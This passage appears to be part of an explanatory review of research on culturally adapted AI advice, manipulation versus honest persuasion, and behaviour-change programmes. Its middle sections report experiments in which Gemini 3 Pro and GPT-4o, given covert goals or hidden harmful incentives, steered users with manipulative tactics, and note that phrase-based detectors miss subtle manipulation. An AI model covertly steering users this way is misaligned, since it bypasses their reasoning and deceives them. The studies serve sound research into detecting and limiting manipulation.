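*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study that compared five GPT models with national surveys and found that the models' values most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In tests, newer models changed their answers according to the user's country and language, but not reliably towards the views of people there.

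Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international study of people's beliefs, to four models, covering 13 combinations of country and language. For each question, they measured the distance between the model's answer and the spread of answers from people in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much closer each kind of prompt brought the model's answers to those of local people, compared with asking in English without naming a country. A minus sign means the model's answers moved further away.

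| Model | Asked in the local language | Told the user's country | Asked to predict a local person's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37, so even GPT-5.4's gain from prediction closed only about a fifth of the gap. Some gap would remain even for a perfect model, because a single answer can't match a divided population. Smaller models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi did no better overall.

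Language has a clearer effect on advice. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about work, friends, partners and family. The models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation. They chose confrontation 34.1% of the time in English and 28.8% in twelve other languages. When told instead to answer in English as a native speaker of one of those languages, they chose it 32.3% of the time, and their written advice gave less help with planning what to do. The questions came from an English-language forum and no native speakers judged the replies, so the study cannot show which advice suits people better.

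Jeripity Venkata asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as an unwanted arranged marriage. Two other AI models scored the 840 replies from 1 (puts the group first) to 5 (puts the individual first). For users outside the United States writing in their own country's language, replies averaged 3.94. Adding a sentence such as "I am from India" lowered the average to 3.74, a shift towards the group, but the models still mostly favoured the individual.

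His main result is that replies were 0.76 points more individualist than local values. That figure is doubtful because he takes local views on women's careers from a survey question that Wedgwood and colleagues list as a measure of trust in institutions.

A single score for a model's culture can also mislead. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, tested 20 models on 224 scenarios, and also tested eleven of the models in Russian. Changing a model's role, the topic or the language could shift scores by more than a fifth of the scale, although the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. An operator should therefore test a model in the role of advisor, on the practices it will give advice about.

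It is not yet known whether models support people's own choices equally well in every language. *Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents* (Ghanbari Haez, 2026), a summary of doctoral research for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, describes a way to score this support. The score is based on whether a reply leaves the decision with the user, widens her options and treats her as competent. A comparison of English, Italian and Persian is planned, but it will cover how models describe social roles. The completed work found that models usually recommend compromise, but put more pressure to defer on people in weaker positions than on people in stronger ones. The summary gives no figures for this finding.

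### Why matching advice to a culture can go wrong

Telling the model where the user comes from, so that it can adapt, may lead it to treat her as a typical member of a group. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models profiles of 1,000 real respondents to the World Values Survey, with details such as age, education, occupation and continent. The models then answered 55 of the survey's questions for each person.

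The researchers checked whether GPT-5.1's answers for each person were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. They were closer for 80.8% of people, whereas a randomly chosen member of the group would be closer about half the time. The profiles barely improved the model's accuracy, raising the average correlation with people's real answers from 0.584 to 0.613.

An advisor that assumes people agree with their culture's customs does the most harm to those who don't. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini and several small open models on scenarios in which a local norm conflicts with what one person wants, such as starting to eat before the host does. On average, the models upheld the norm more often in South Asian, East Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western or Latin American ones. The models also gave people less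 freedom to depart from their own country's norms than they gave foreigners. If advisors built on larger models behave similarly, a Pakistani woman who wants to break with a Pakistani custom would get less support than a foreign visitor would.

The same researchers asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States about such scenarios. People agreed with each other least about scenarios set in their own country. This may be because outsiders accept the norm as the scenario states it, while insiders know the exceptions. An advisor that tells Indian users what Indians do is therefore most likely to oversimplify for the people who know those norms best.

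Matching advice to a culture can also favour whoever has power in it. In the Lahore household, "respect your elders" helps the mother-in-law, and the mother has to live with the result. She may be asking a chatbot because she disagrees with everyone she could ask at home. Even an accurate survey average can't settle her question. Advice more individualist than the local average may reflect cultural bias, or it may be what a woman resisting an unwanted marriage needs. Philosophers disagree about how far outsiders may judge such customs, but an advisor can at least avoid assuming that the user agrees with the customs.

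Ignoring culture altogether doesn't solve the problem either, because the model would then fall back on its own defaults. Three alternatives are better, and an operator can combine them.

The most direct way to avoid such assumptions is to ask the user. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with conversations, the share of people whom GPT-5.1 pulled towards their group fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. But its accuracy also fell, to slightly below what it achieved with no information. The conversations were simulated and concerned careers or investments, so they probably revealed little about religion or family. These results are good evidence against relying on labels, but weaker evidence that any long conversation helps. The advisor should ask about the decision itself, for example whether the mother wants to speak to her mother-in-law herself or knows someone the older woman listens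 to.

If the mother doesn't know, the advisor can offer several local viewpoints. Some women in her position might ask their husband to raise the matter, some might ask a doctor or an aunt, and some would refuse the honey outright. Most of the models in Wedgwood and colleagues' study predicted local opinion better than they adapted to it, which gives this approach some support. But models are poor at identifying where people disagree. In the study by Borah and colleagues, the best correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was only 0.24. The advisor should therefore present these views as possibilities, without claiming to know how common each one is.

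In local review, people who know the place read sample replies before launch. The closest evidence is old and indirect. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on feedback from people of many cultures. The share of culturally harmful replies from one model, Mistral 7B, fell from 72% to 3%. The test questions were deliberately provocative, such as how Bengalis exploit the poor, so the result is weak evidence about everyday advice.

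A review panel made up only of elders would probably approve advice to obey elders, so the panel should also include young wives, members of minorities and people who have given up the practice under discussion. Reviewers should score the advisor's replies separately, because in a group the youngest may feel unable to disagree. The panel can catch wrong facts and insulting phrases, but the advisor still has to learn from each user what she wants.

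### The paired-request test

An operator can test whether an advisor treats people differently because of their culture by sending it the same request twice with one detail changed. For example, a mother writes that her mother-in-law gives the newborn honey and asks what to do, saying in one version that she is from Pakistan and in the other that she is from Britain. Other pairs change only her language or only her faith.

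Jeripity Venkata's design is a good model for separating the effect of language from that of country. He sent requests in English and in the local language, with and without the sentence naming the country. It also helps to vary where a person comes from separately from where she lives. A Pakistani mother in Leeds uses British clinics and lives under British law, so her origin alone should rarely change what the advisor tells her about clinics or the law.

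Some differences between replies are justified. A woman who asks about leaving her marriage needs different facts in Lahore than in Leeds because divorce and custody law differ. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that replies often looked unsafe in light of a user's history, which is another reason not to demand identical answers. Before reading the replies, the operator should write down which facts could justify a difference, because it is easy to invent a justification afterwards.

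| What to count | A difference that facts can justify | A difference that needs fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the reply warns about the honey | None, because the danger to a newborn is the same | Only the British mother gets a warning |
| Whether it advises her to insist, give way, seek a mediator or break off contact | She has said that a quarrel could cost her the house | It tells the Pakistani mother to give way and the British one to insist |
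| Where it sends her for help | Different clinics, helplines or laws where she lives | It offers a doctor to one mother and only an elder to the other |
| Whether it asks what she wants and gives options | Her message already says what she wants | It asks one mother and instructs the other |
| What it says about her culture or faith | She asked for religious advice, and the claim is accurate | It tells her what Muslims believe when she only named her faith |

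*The Culture Within* (2026) provides a scheme for coding how replies treat a custom. It records whether a reply follows the custom, follows it with a caveat, challenges it, silently recommends something else or makes no clear recommendation. It also records whether the reply presents its advice as the custom of the country. The operator should count the names of countries and faiths, then remove them so that coders don't know which version they are reading. Jeripity Venkata's AI judges knew each user's country, which may have affected their scores.

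The operator needs many different requests rather than many repeats of one. Didenko and colleagues calculated that counting every repeat as a separate observation would have made their margins of error look about 5.5 times too small. Suppose an operator writes 100 requests about disputes with older relatives and sends each in a Pakistani and a British version. In 65 pairs, the replies agree on whether to give way. In 25 pairs, only the reply to the Pakistani version advises giving way, and in 10, only the reply to the British version does. If the country made no difference, the 35 mismatched pairs would split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the operator should investigate.

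The test can only reveal differences between replies, so an advisor that tells every mother to set firm boundaries would pass. Local reviewers therefore need to read the matching replies too. In the honey example, they should check that every reply includes the same warning, a clinic near the mother's home, and a question about whom her mother-in-law listens to.

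## Telling honest persuasion from manipulation

Suppose the charity behind the Lahore chatbot learns that mothers more readily stop giving their babies honey after seeing a genuine photograph of a baby with botulism on a ventilator. The charity could have the chatbot show the photograph to every mother who mentions honey, without telling her why. This would involve no lie and might protect babies, but many people would still feel uneasy. Philosophers disagree about whether that unease is justified because they disagree about what makes influence manipulative.

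### Three accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) treats their account as an especially influential version of this view. A message can count as open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet knows roughly who put it there and why, and can allow for that when deciding whether to smoke.

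In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a manipulator to someone who adjusts levers inside another person. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. We should believe what is true and attend to what is relevant, our desires should match what we think we have most reason to do, and our emotions should fit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move them further from these ideals. Lying does this, but telling the truth can too, as when Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful largely by pointing out things that prove nothing, such as a misplaced handkerchief. Deliberately leaving out a relevant fact also counts, as when a fundraiser doesn't mention that most of the money goes on overheads.

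In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk looks instead at how the manipulator chooses a method. On his account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he switches to "indifference", because "careless" suggested somebody lazy and many manipulators plan with great care.

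### The same four cases under each account

The table applies the three accounts to things the charity's chatbot might do.

| What the chatbot does | Hidden influence | Noggle's ideals | Klenk's indifference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shows the true but frightening photograph | Manipulative if the charity hides why the mother is seeing it | Manipulative if the charity means to frighten her more than the danger warrants | Manipulative if the charity chose it because fear works, whether or not it informs her |
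| Enrols her in daily feeding reminders through a pre-ticked box on a second screen | Manipulative if she is unlikely to notice | Manipulative if the charity deliberately keeps from her that she has a choice | Manipulative if the charity chose the default only because it raises enrolment |
| Tells her that a mother as clever as she is will surely stop the honey | Not manipulative if she can see what the flattery is for | Manipulative, because her cleverness has no bearing on whether honey is safe | Manipulative if the charity chose flattery only because it works |
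| Describes babies who fell ill and omits that most babies who eat honey do not | Manipulative if she cannot tell that the account is one-sided | Manipulative, because the omitted fact is relevant | Perhaps not manipulative, if the charity wants her to see a real reason |

Klenk argues that influence can be manipulative even when it isn't hidden, and borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels, although he made no secret of what he was doing. Those who think manipulation must be hidden can answer that Janice knew about the pressure and took it into account. On their view, she acted on a poor reason if she could have resisted, and her father coerced her if she couldn't.

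That answer seems strained, since people ordinarily call guilt trips manipulative and few would say that Janice's father coerced her. Klenk also points out that requiring the influence to stay hidden oddly makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. On this view, a salesman has not manipulated a customer who sees through his trick. Policymakers might then teach the public to spot tricks and leave alone the people who play them. A defender could say that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, which avoids this problem but still doesn't cover Janice's case.

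Noggle's account works well for Janice's case, but applying it requires judging which emotions are appropriate, and he admits that reasonable people often disagree about that. For example, a paediatrician who has treated infant botulism and a grandmother who has raised six children on honey would disagree about how much a mother should fear the disease. An advisor that relies on the paediatrician's answer is taking a side in that disagreement.

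Klenk's definition of manipulation can miss selective arguments. It depends on whether the influencer cares about revealing reasons *for* the desired action, and doesn't mention reasons against it. On a literal reading, a charity that sincerely wants mothers to understand botulism could leave out how rare it is without manipulating anyone. An operator who adopts his test should add a requirement to give reasons against the action too.

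Every feeding plan has a default, but that does not justify picking one that works because mothers overlook it. Some defenders of nudges argue that designers cannot avoid influencing people, because a form must have some default and a cafeteria must put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the reply that passengers on a crowded train inevitably bump into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

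### Whether a good goal excuses the method

A method can be manipulative even when its goal is good. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, makes this point about AI systems that steer people towards better health or learning, which still raise an ethical problem if they bypass people's reasoning or consent. Whether the goal can justify manipulation is a separate question, and several philosophers think it sometimes can. Hardly anyone would object to tricking a kidnapper into releasing a child. If a parent plans to have a daughter's genitals cut next week, a lie that prevented it might be defensible too.

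An AI advisor has less excuse for using a trick in a good cause than a relative who knows the family. It acts on what one person has typed, and if its operator permits the trick, the advisor will use it in thousands of households that the operator knows nothing about. The officials behind Botswana's formula policy also meant well, but a mother with dirty water had good reason to refuse the formula. Honest persuasion gives her the chance to explain that her water is dirty, which the officials had missed, while manipulation works by getting round her reasons.

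Lahore has no emergency of this kind. The truth about honey is short and alarming enough, and the advisor has time to give it.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how often Gemini 3 Pro uses manipulative tactics and how much people change their minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

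The researchers distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They hold that manipulation always harms the process because it does not respect a person's ability to decide for herself. It harms the outcome only if it succeeds and the change is bad for her. If a chatbot makes up a story about a baby dying and the mother stops giving honey, it has harmed the process, though the outcome may be good. Honest advice can harm the outcome without harming the process, as when a nurse in Botswana sincerely recommended formula to a mother without clean water.

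The researchers assigned participants by chance to three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** the model had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- **Control:** participants turned over information cards on a screen and did not talk to the model.

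The cards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a biased conversation adds to biased reading material, not how either would compare with balanced advice.

The 3,189 people in the health studies believed they were testing an AI health platform. They chose sleep, digestion or inflammation as a topic, then compared two invented supplements. One sleep tablet, for example, worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning, while the other took over an hour and had few side effects. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100, either had at least five exchanges with the chatbot or read the cards, and then rated it again. They could then ask to consult a health adviser, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

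The researchers published the number of people behind each result, which gives these percentages:

| Result in the health studies | Cards | Covert goal only | Covert goal and manipulative tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the promoted supplement after preferring the other | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Moved at least halfway to full preference for the promoted supplement, having leaned towards it or been neutral | 58% | 50% | 59% |
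| Asked to consult a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report the comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of people it happened to divided by the number it didn't happen to. With manipulative tactics, 271 people switched and 221 did not, so the odds were 1.23. With the cards, 234 switched and 271 did not, so the odds were 0.86. Dividing 1.23 by 0.86 gives an odds ratio of 1.42, with a margin of error from 1.11 to 1.82. The share of people who switched was about 9 percentage points higher with manipulative tactics (55%) than with the cards (46%), so the ratio does not mean that 42% more people switched.

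The model with only a covert goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening a preference (odds ratio 0.73). It also seemed less effective at getting people to switch, but that difference could be due to chance. Neither version of the chatbot detectably affected whether people consulted an adviser or spent their bonus. The instruction to manipulate therefore changed people's preferences, but there was no clear sign that it changed their behaviour.

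People may be easier to manipulate about health than these results suggest. The chatbot was more effective in finance, where 62% to 65% of people switched after talking to it, compared with 35% after reading the cards. But the health cards were unusually persuasive. They took the form of reviews by other users, and 46% of the people who read them switched, against 31% in the policy studies. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable than the policy chatbot, perhaps because the model's safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. A livelier chatbot with convincing stories from other mothers might do much better.

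The results also varied by country, with participants in India differing from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely to become more confident in a belief but more likely to take some action. A test on British volunteers would therefore be a poor guide to how a chatbot would affect people in Lahore, and even the Indian results might not apply there.

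### Why counting manipulative phrases is not enough

The researchers also had another AI model search the replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning a group of people, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, and casting doubt on their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model being tested was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal.

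One version used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies as the other, but the two did not differ significantly on any outcome in the public policy studies. Some cues may put people off, since appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's position. Maligning a group and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more movement towards it.

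These links are only correlations. A model may appeal to fear because a participant is already resisting, in which case the fear did not cause the resistance. The AI judge was also right about 95% of the time on clear cases but only 57% of the time on a set that the researchers chose for its difficulty. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. In health, the instruction to manipulate did make people more likely to switch, so a health operator cannot assume that such tactics are harmless because they failed in politics.

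Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap between manipulative wording and its effect. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, either to help the user or to do something harmful, such as making the user dependent on it. The researchers then scored the conversations using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and deception. Only a general rating of persuasiveness predicted how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak, at 0.14.

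A subtle reply can influence people strongly without containing any phrase that a detector recognises. In DeepMind's studies, the model had a covert goal in every conversation, including those where it used no cue. On the hidden-influence account, all those conversations were attempts at manipulation. The condition without explicit steering closely resembles the charity's plan, because the model was told to be truthful while pursuing an undisclosed goal. An operator like the charity could therefore pass a check for manipulative phrases and still be manipulating its users.

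### Persuasion by weight of information

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that filling replies with facts is an effective way to persuade people, and this looks much more respectable than using fear or flattery. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the richness of the facts in a reply mattered more than the model's size or how far it tailored the message to the person.

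Honest persuasion gives people facts to weigh, but those facts need to be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims made by the models and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Models trained or prompted to produce many facts apparently produce more false ones.

On Noggle's account, such a model could mislead people by giving them false beliefs or by overwhelming them. He describes a manipulator who gives someone so much irrelevant information that she cannot concentrate on what matters. A reply with twenty claims about infant feeding may look like a careful argument, but a tired mother cannot check them at midnight and may give in because there are so many. Noggle would call such a reply manipulative only if somebody intended that effect. Two or three facts are enough to answer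 a question about honey. The conversations studied were political, so the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may be different for health questions with settled answers, but an operator that trains or prompts an advisor to persuade should still measure its accuracy again afterwards.

### What the rules would allow

The charity could present its chatbot as a general baby-care helper. The chatbot would tell mothers only true things, but it would choose those that favour feeding babies only breast milk and never mention this goal. Would the rules that bind AI developers prohibit this?

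Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, probably rules out manipulation even when the goal is good. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should not influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. It may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not create false impressions through selective emphasis. The constitution also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. But organisations that deploy Claude may keep their instructions confidential, so a mother might get honest answers from Claude and still not learn that a charity had set it a goal.

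OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, is less clear on this case. The December 2025 version says that the assistant should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and its examples of steering include hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising some views. The charity's method fits these examples well, but the agenda is the charity's rather than the assistant's, so the charity could argue that the rule does not apply. The Spec also says that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for manipulation at scale or to undermine human autonomy, which would give the company grounds to object.

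Both documents describe what a company wants its models to do, but a model may not comply. DeepMind's model was instructed not to deceive anyone, but nearly 9% of its replies still contained a manipulative cue. An operator therefore has to test the chatbot's actual replies.

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, but it covers only some forms of manipulation. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty. Akbulut and colleagues point out that these bans apply only where the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, which in their terms means the Act prohibits manipulation for its outcome rather than its process.

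The charity's campaign would therefore probably be lawful in Europe if it helped babies. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, discuss a very similar case, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission does not consider it likely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting. A covert campaign for infant formula in a place with dirty water would be different, because it would endanger babies and the Act counts harm to other people as well as to the user.

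The law's restraint is defensible, because regulators cannot examine every flattering sentence and a ban on all hidden influence might cover ordinary advertising. But it also means that an operator can comply with Article 5 and still treat its users in a way they would resent if they found out.

### Three checks before launch

An operator can catch much of this with three questions about each method it plans to use.

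**Would the influence still work if users were told about it?** The operator should write down, in words a user would understand, who set the goal and why the chatbot uses this method. For the photograph, an honest version might read, "A breastfeeding charity runs this service. We show this picture because frightened parents are more likely to stop giving honey." If the charity would be embarrassed to show mothers that explanation, it should change the method. A better version might read, "This picture shows what botulism does. It is rare, but it can stop a baby breathing."

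The operator can also test disclosure by telling a random half of users about the goal and the method, then comparing how many in each half take the advice. If far fewer of the informed users take it, the advice may have depended on concealment. They may also distrust the charity for other reasons, so the operator should ask some of them why they refused. The method may be manipulative even if disclosure makes no difference, because guilt trips like the one Janice's father used can work when everyone involved recognises them.

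**Does the person also get the evidence against the advice?** They need the facts that could lead a sensible person to decide against it, but not every weak objection. For advice against giving babies honey, the main such fact is that most babies who eat it never fall ill. For advice on formula, it is the risk from dirty water. The operator can show a reviewer the chatbot's replies and ask what a well-informed opponent of the advice would add. If the reviewer thinks of something important, the chatbot should have included it.

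**Can the person refuse without being penalised?** A mother who says she will keep giving her baby honey should still get help with the baby's sleep. The chatbot should not use a colder tone, imply that she is a bad mother or raise the subject again each evening. It should not report her to the clinic merely for refusing, or make her search through settings to stop the reminders. Testers can play one mother who politely declines and another who agrees, then compare the help each receives afterwards.

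## Choosing a method: information, stories, ritual, money, shame or group discussion

An honest method can still fail to change behaviour. The charity in Lahore could tell every mother the truth about honey, say openly who runs the chatbot and let her refuse without penalty, and the grandmothers might still give babies honey. Health and development programmes have tried at least six ways of changing what families do, and researchers have tested all six in randomised trials. Some leave people much freer than others to make up their own minds.

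### Specific facts about risk

In the early 2000s, Kenya's official school lessons on HIV taught teenagers to avoid sex until marriage. They did not mention condoms and treated every partner as equally risky, although a Kenyan man of 25 was far more likely to have HIV than a boy of 16. In about half of the teenage pregnancies that researchers later recorded, the man was more than five years older than the girl, and in 70% he had been giving her regular cash. Only 29% of girls knew that men over 25 were more often infected than teenage boys.

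*Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (Dupas, 2011) compared two kinds of lesson in 328 primary schools. Half the schools, chosen at random, received teacher training in the official curriculum. In 71 schools, also chosen at random, a charity worker spent 40 minutes with the oldest pupils, who were about 15. The charity worker showed a short cartoon about a "sugar daddy", led a discussion and wrote HIV rates from the nearby city of Kisumu on the blackboard. The rates were 4% for boys aged 15 to 19, 28% for men in their late twenties and 32% for men in their thirties.

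The teacher training led to more lessons about HIV but had no effect on how many girls became pregnant within a year. The single visit reduced that number by 28%. According to J-PAL, pregnancies by men at least five years older fell by 61%, and pregnancies by boys of the girls' own age did not rise. Dupas concluded that teenagers were readier to change whom they slept with than to give up sex, and the visit told them about a safer choice that they were willing to make.

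In Dupas's trial, abstinence-only lessons that hid the low-risk option from girls achieved nothing. Some people defend such lessons by arguing that hiding the option could benefit public health, because a girl who accepts a small risk for herself may later infect others. Dupas takes this argument seriously. But even if the lessons had worked, they would have kept a girl who was going to have sex anyway from learning what she most needed to know.

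The charity's visitors were not fully candid either. Following government policy, they answered questions about condoms but did not raise the subject. The Kisumu figures on the blackboard ranked partners correctly by risk, but they probably exaggerated the danger to rural pupils because they were much higher than the national figures (only 0.4% of Kenyan boys aged 15 to 19 had HIV).

Attempts to repeat the result elsewhere have partly succeeded. Angrist and Anabwani (2026, *The messenger matters*) tested a nearly identical lesson in 343 schools in Botswana. Pregnancies fell by 40% where young adults were assigned to give the lesson, but there was no detectable effect where teachers were. Teachers may have been less likely to give the lesson at all, so the difference doesn't prove that pupils ignored them. A year later, only about a quarter of the gain in knowledge remained in both groups.

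Organisations that considered expanding the Botswana programme read its results less favourably. The Global Innovation Fund reports that fewer girls said they were pregnant, but that visual checks found slightly more pregnancies in one of the groups that received the lesson. In *Ambiguous results and clear decision-making*, Evidence Action explains why it decided not to expand the programme. The lesson warned girls about men in their forties, but the girls' older boyfriends were usually in their twenties. Evidence Action feared that girls had learned that these men were *less* risky than they had thought, which could lead them to choose the wrong partners even if every figure in the lesson was true.

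It is also unclear how much the specific figures matter. IPA's *The Role of Information and Social Learning on Risky Sexual Behavior* describes a trial in Cameroon in which pregnancies fell by more than 25%, with little difference between the kinds of HIV lesson. A vivid reminder of the risk may have been enough in that trial.

Of the six methods, giving information is the closest to what an AI advisor already does. The advisor should compare the options the user actually has, including those that reduce the risk without removing it. If a girl asks about an older boyfriend, it should tell her about condoms and testing even if she doesn't mention them. It should also say where a figure comes from, and admit when it has none for her area. Nobody knows whether teenagers would treat a chatbot more like a teacher or a slightly older friend.

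### Stories

Sonja Vogt and her colleagues found that families in Gezira, Sudan, already disagreed about female genital cutting, and they dramatised that disagreement on film. They made four feature films about one extended Sudanese family. Three include a 27-minute subplot in which relatives argue over whether to continue cutting. The relatives argue about health, religion and morals in one film, marriage prospects in another, and both sets of issues in the third. The fourth film, used as the control, leaves the subject out.

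*Changing cultural attitudes towards female genital cutting* (Vogt, Mohmmed Zaid and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments with films and reports that the films improved attitudes towards uncut girls. It also reports that the effect of one film, which contained the widest range of arguments on both sides, lasted relatively well. About 8,000 adults in 127 communities took part, according to an article by one of the researchers in The Conversation. The researchers randomly assigned films to individuals in one experiment and to groups of communities in the other. They measured attitudes with a reaction-time test, which makes it harder for people to give the answer an interviewer wants. The experiments did not show whether fewer girls underwent cutting.

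A more recent trial, *Drama and Doctrine* (Mousa, Mohamed and Green, 2026), tested a drama that takes a side. Egypt banned female genital cutting (FGC) in 2008, but 87.5% of women there have undergone it, and doctors and nurses now do much of the cutting. The researchers made 90-minute films from *Berry Leaves*, a television serial that the United Nations Population Fund had helped to develop with the government's backing. They randomly assigned viewing sessions in Luxor to show a story about FGC and early marriage, one about family planning, or one about neither subject.

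In the FGC film, a young mother called Dalila resists her grandmother's demand that her daughter Anhar be cut. Scholars at Al-Azhar, Egypt's leading Islamic institution, tell Dalila that Islam does not require it. The grandmother has Anhar cut anyway. Anhar develops an infection, has to marry at 15 and dies after complications in pregnancy.

Two weeks later, 332 viewers answered a telephone survey. Opposition to FGC was 0.19 standard deviations higher among those who had seen the FGC film than among the others, a small effect by the usual rule of thumb. Beliefs about the health risks of FGC changed more. The family planning film had weak and inconsistent effects, perhaps because more than 80% of viewers already approved of contraception after a first child. Neither film changed viewers' opinions on wife-beating or how much they thought their community supported FGC or family planning.

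These results need some caution. Mousa and colleagues replaced one of the three questions in their measure of opposition after registering their plan. Almost all the viewers of the FGC film were women, compared with about half the viewers of the film that covered neither subject, although the analysis adjusts for this. A second trial in Sohag, a poorer area, found estimates in the same direction after seven months, but about 84% of participants dropped out before the end. As in Sudan, there is no measure of actual cutting. However, one viewer told an interviewer that after she described the film to her relatives, they gave up a plan to have a cousin cut.

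### Whether persuasive drama is honest

Researchers think drama persuades partly because viewers who are absorbed in a story argue back less. A man who would stop listening to a health worker after one sentence may hear out the character Dalila, and so learn reasons he would otherwise have missed. But he may also accept a weak argument that he would have challenged in a conversation.

Anhar dies after being cut. Some girls do, but most survive, so a viewer who takes her story as typical learns something false. Novelists often write about unusual deaths without being accused of manipulation, but a public agency that commissions such a story to change what parents do has a stronger duty not to mislead them about how common these deaths are.

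The Sudanese films do better on this point because the relatives who favour cutting make their case. Being fair apparently didn't make the films less effective, since the one with the most arguments had the most lasting effect. *Berry Leaves* seems less even-handed, but it corrected a real error, since only 60% of the Luxor participants who had an opinion knew beforehand that FGC harms health. Viewers of the FGC film were also more likely to say that they had recently discussed the subject with relatives, friends or neighbours. If they argued about the film afterwards, the drama only delayed their counter-arguments.

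Stories can persuade people of lies just as well as truths. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott discuss evidence that radio broadcasts increased violence during the Rwandan genocide. A persuasive story isn't necessarily right, so a sponsor has to justify its message separately.

Stories used to change behaviour can rest on uncertain history. In a trial registered in Sierra Leone, *Using narratives to change beliefs about Female Genital Cutting in Sierra Leone*, Corno (2025) plans to show half of 3,500 mothers a short video that links the origins of the practice to enslaved women on the Red Sea route. There is some evidence for this link. In Veronika Perkova's interview *Lucia Corno*, Corno describes a study of 28 African countries in which women were more likely to have been cut if their ethnic group's ancestors had been more exposed to that trade. But a correlation across 28 countries does not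 show how the practice began in a given village in Sierra Leone, and its origin does not settle what it means to people today. A mother may reasonably want to know the history, but the video should tell her how uncertain it is.

An AI advisor could write a story for a single user, which would be riskier than television because nobody else would see it to challenge it. Egyptians argued in cafés and newspapers about a recent Ramadan drama on divorce, and Al-Azhar condemned it. The advisor should label fiction as fiction, say how common the events are and never cast the user's own child as the victim. One advantage over a film is that the user can question the advisor. For the mother in Lahore, it might write a short scene in which a young woman and her mother-in-law disagree about honey and both have good reasons, then ask which parts sound like her own family.

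### Keeping the ceremony without the cut

The Bondo initiation in Sierra Leone lasts about four weeks and ends with genital cutting. Afterwards a girl belongs to a network of women who can lend her money or help her against a violent husband. A local organisation, the Amazonian Initiative Movement, proposed keeping the ceremony and replacing the cut with another sign, such as a tattoo.

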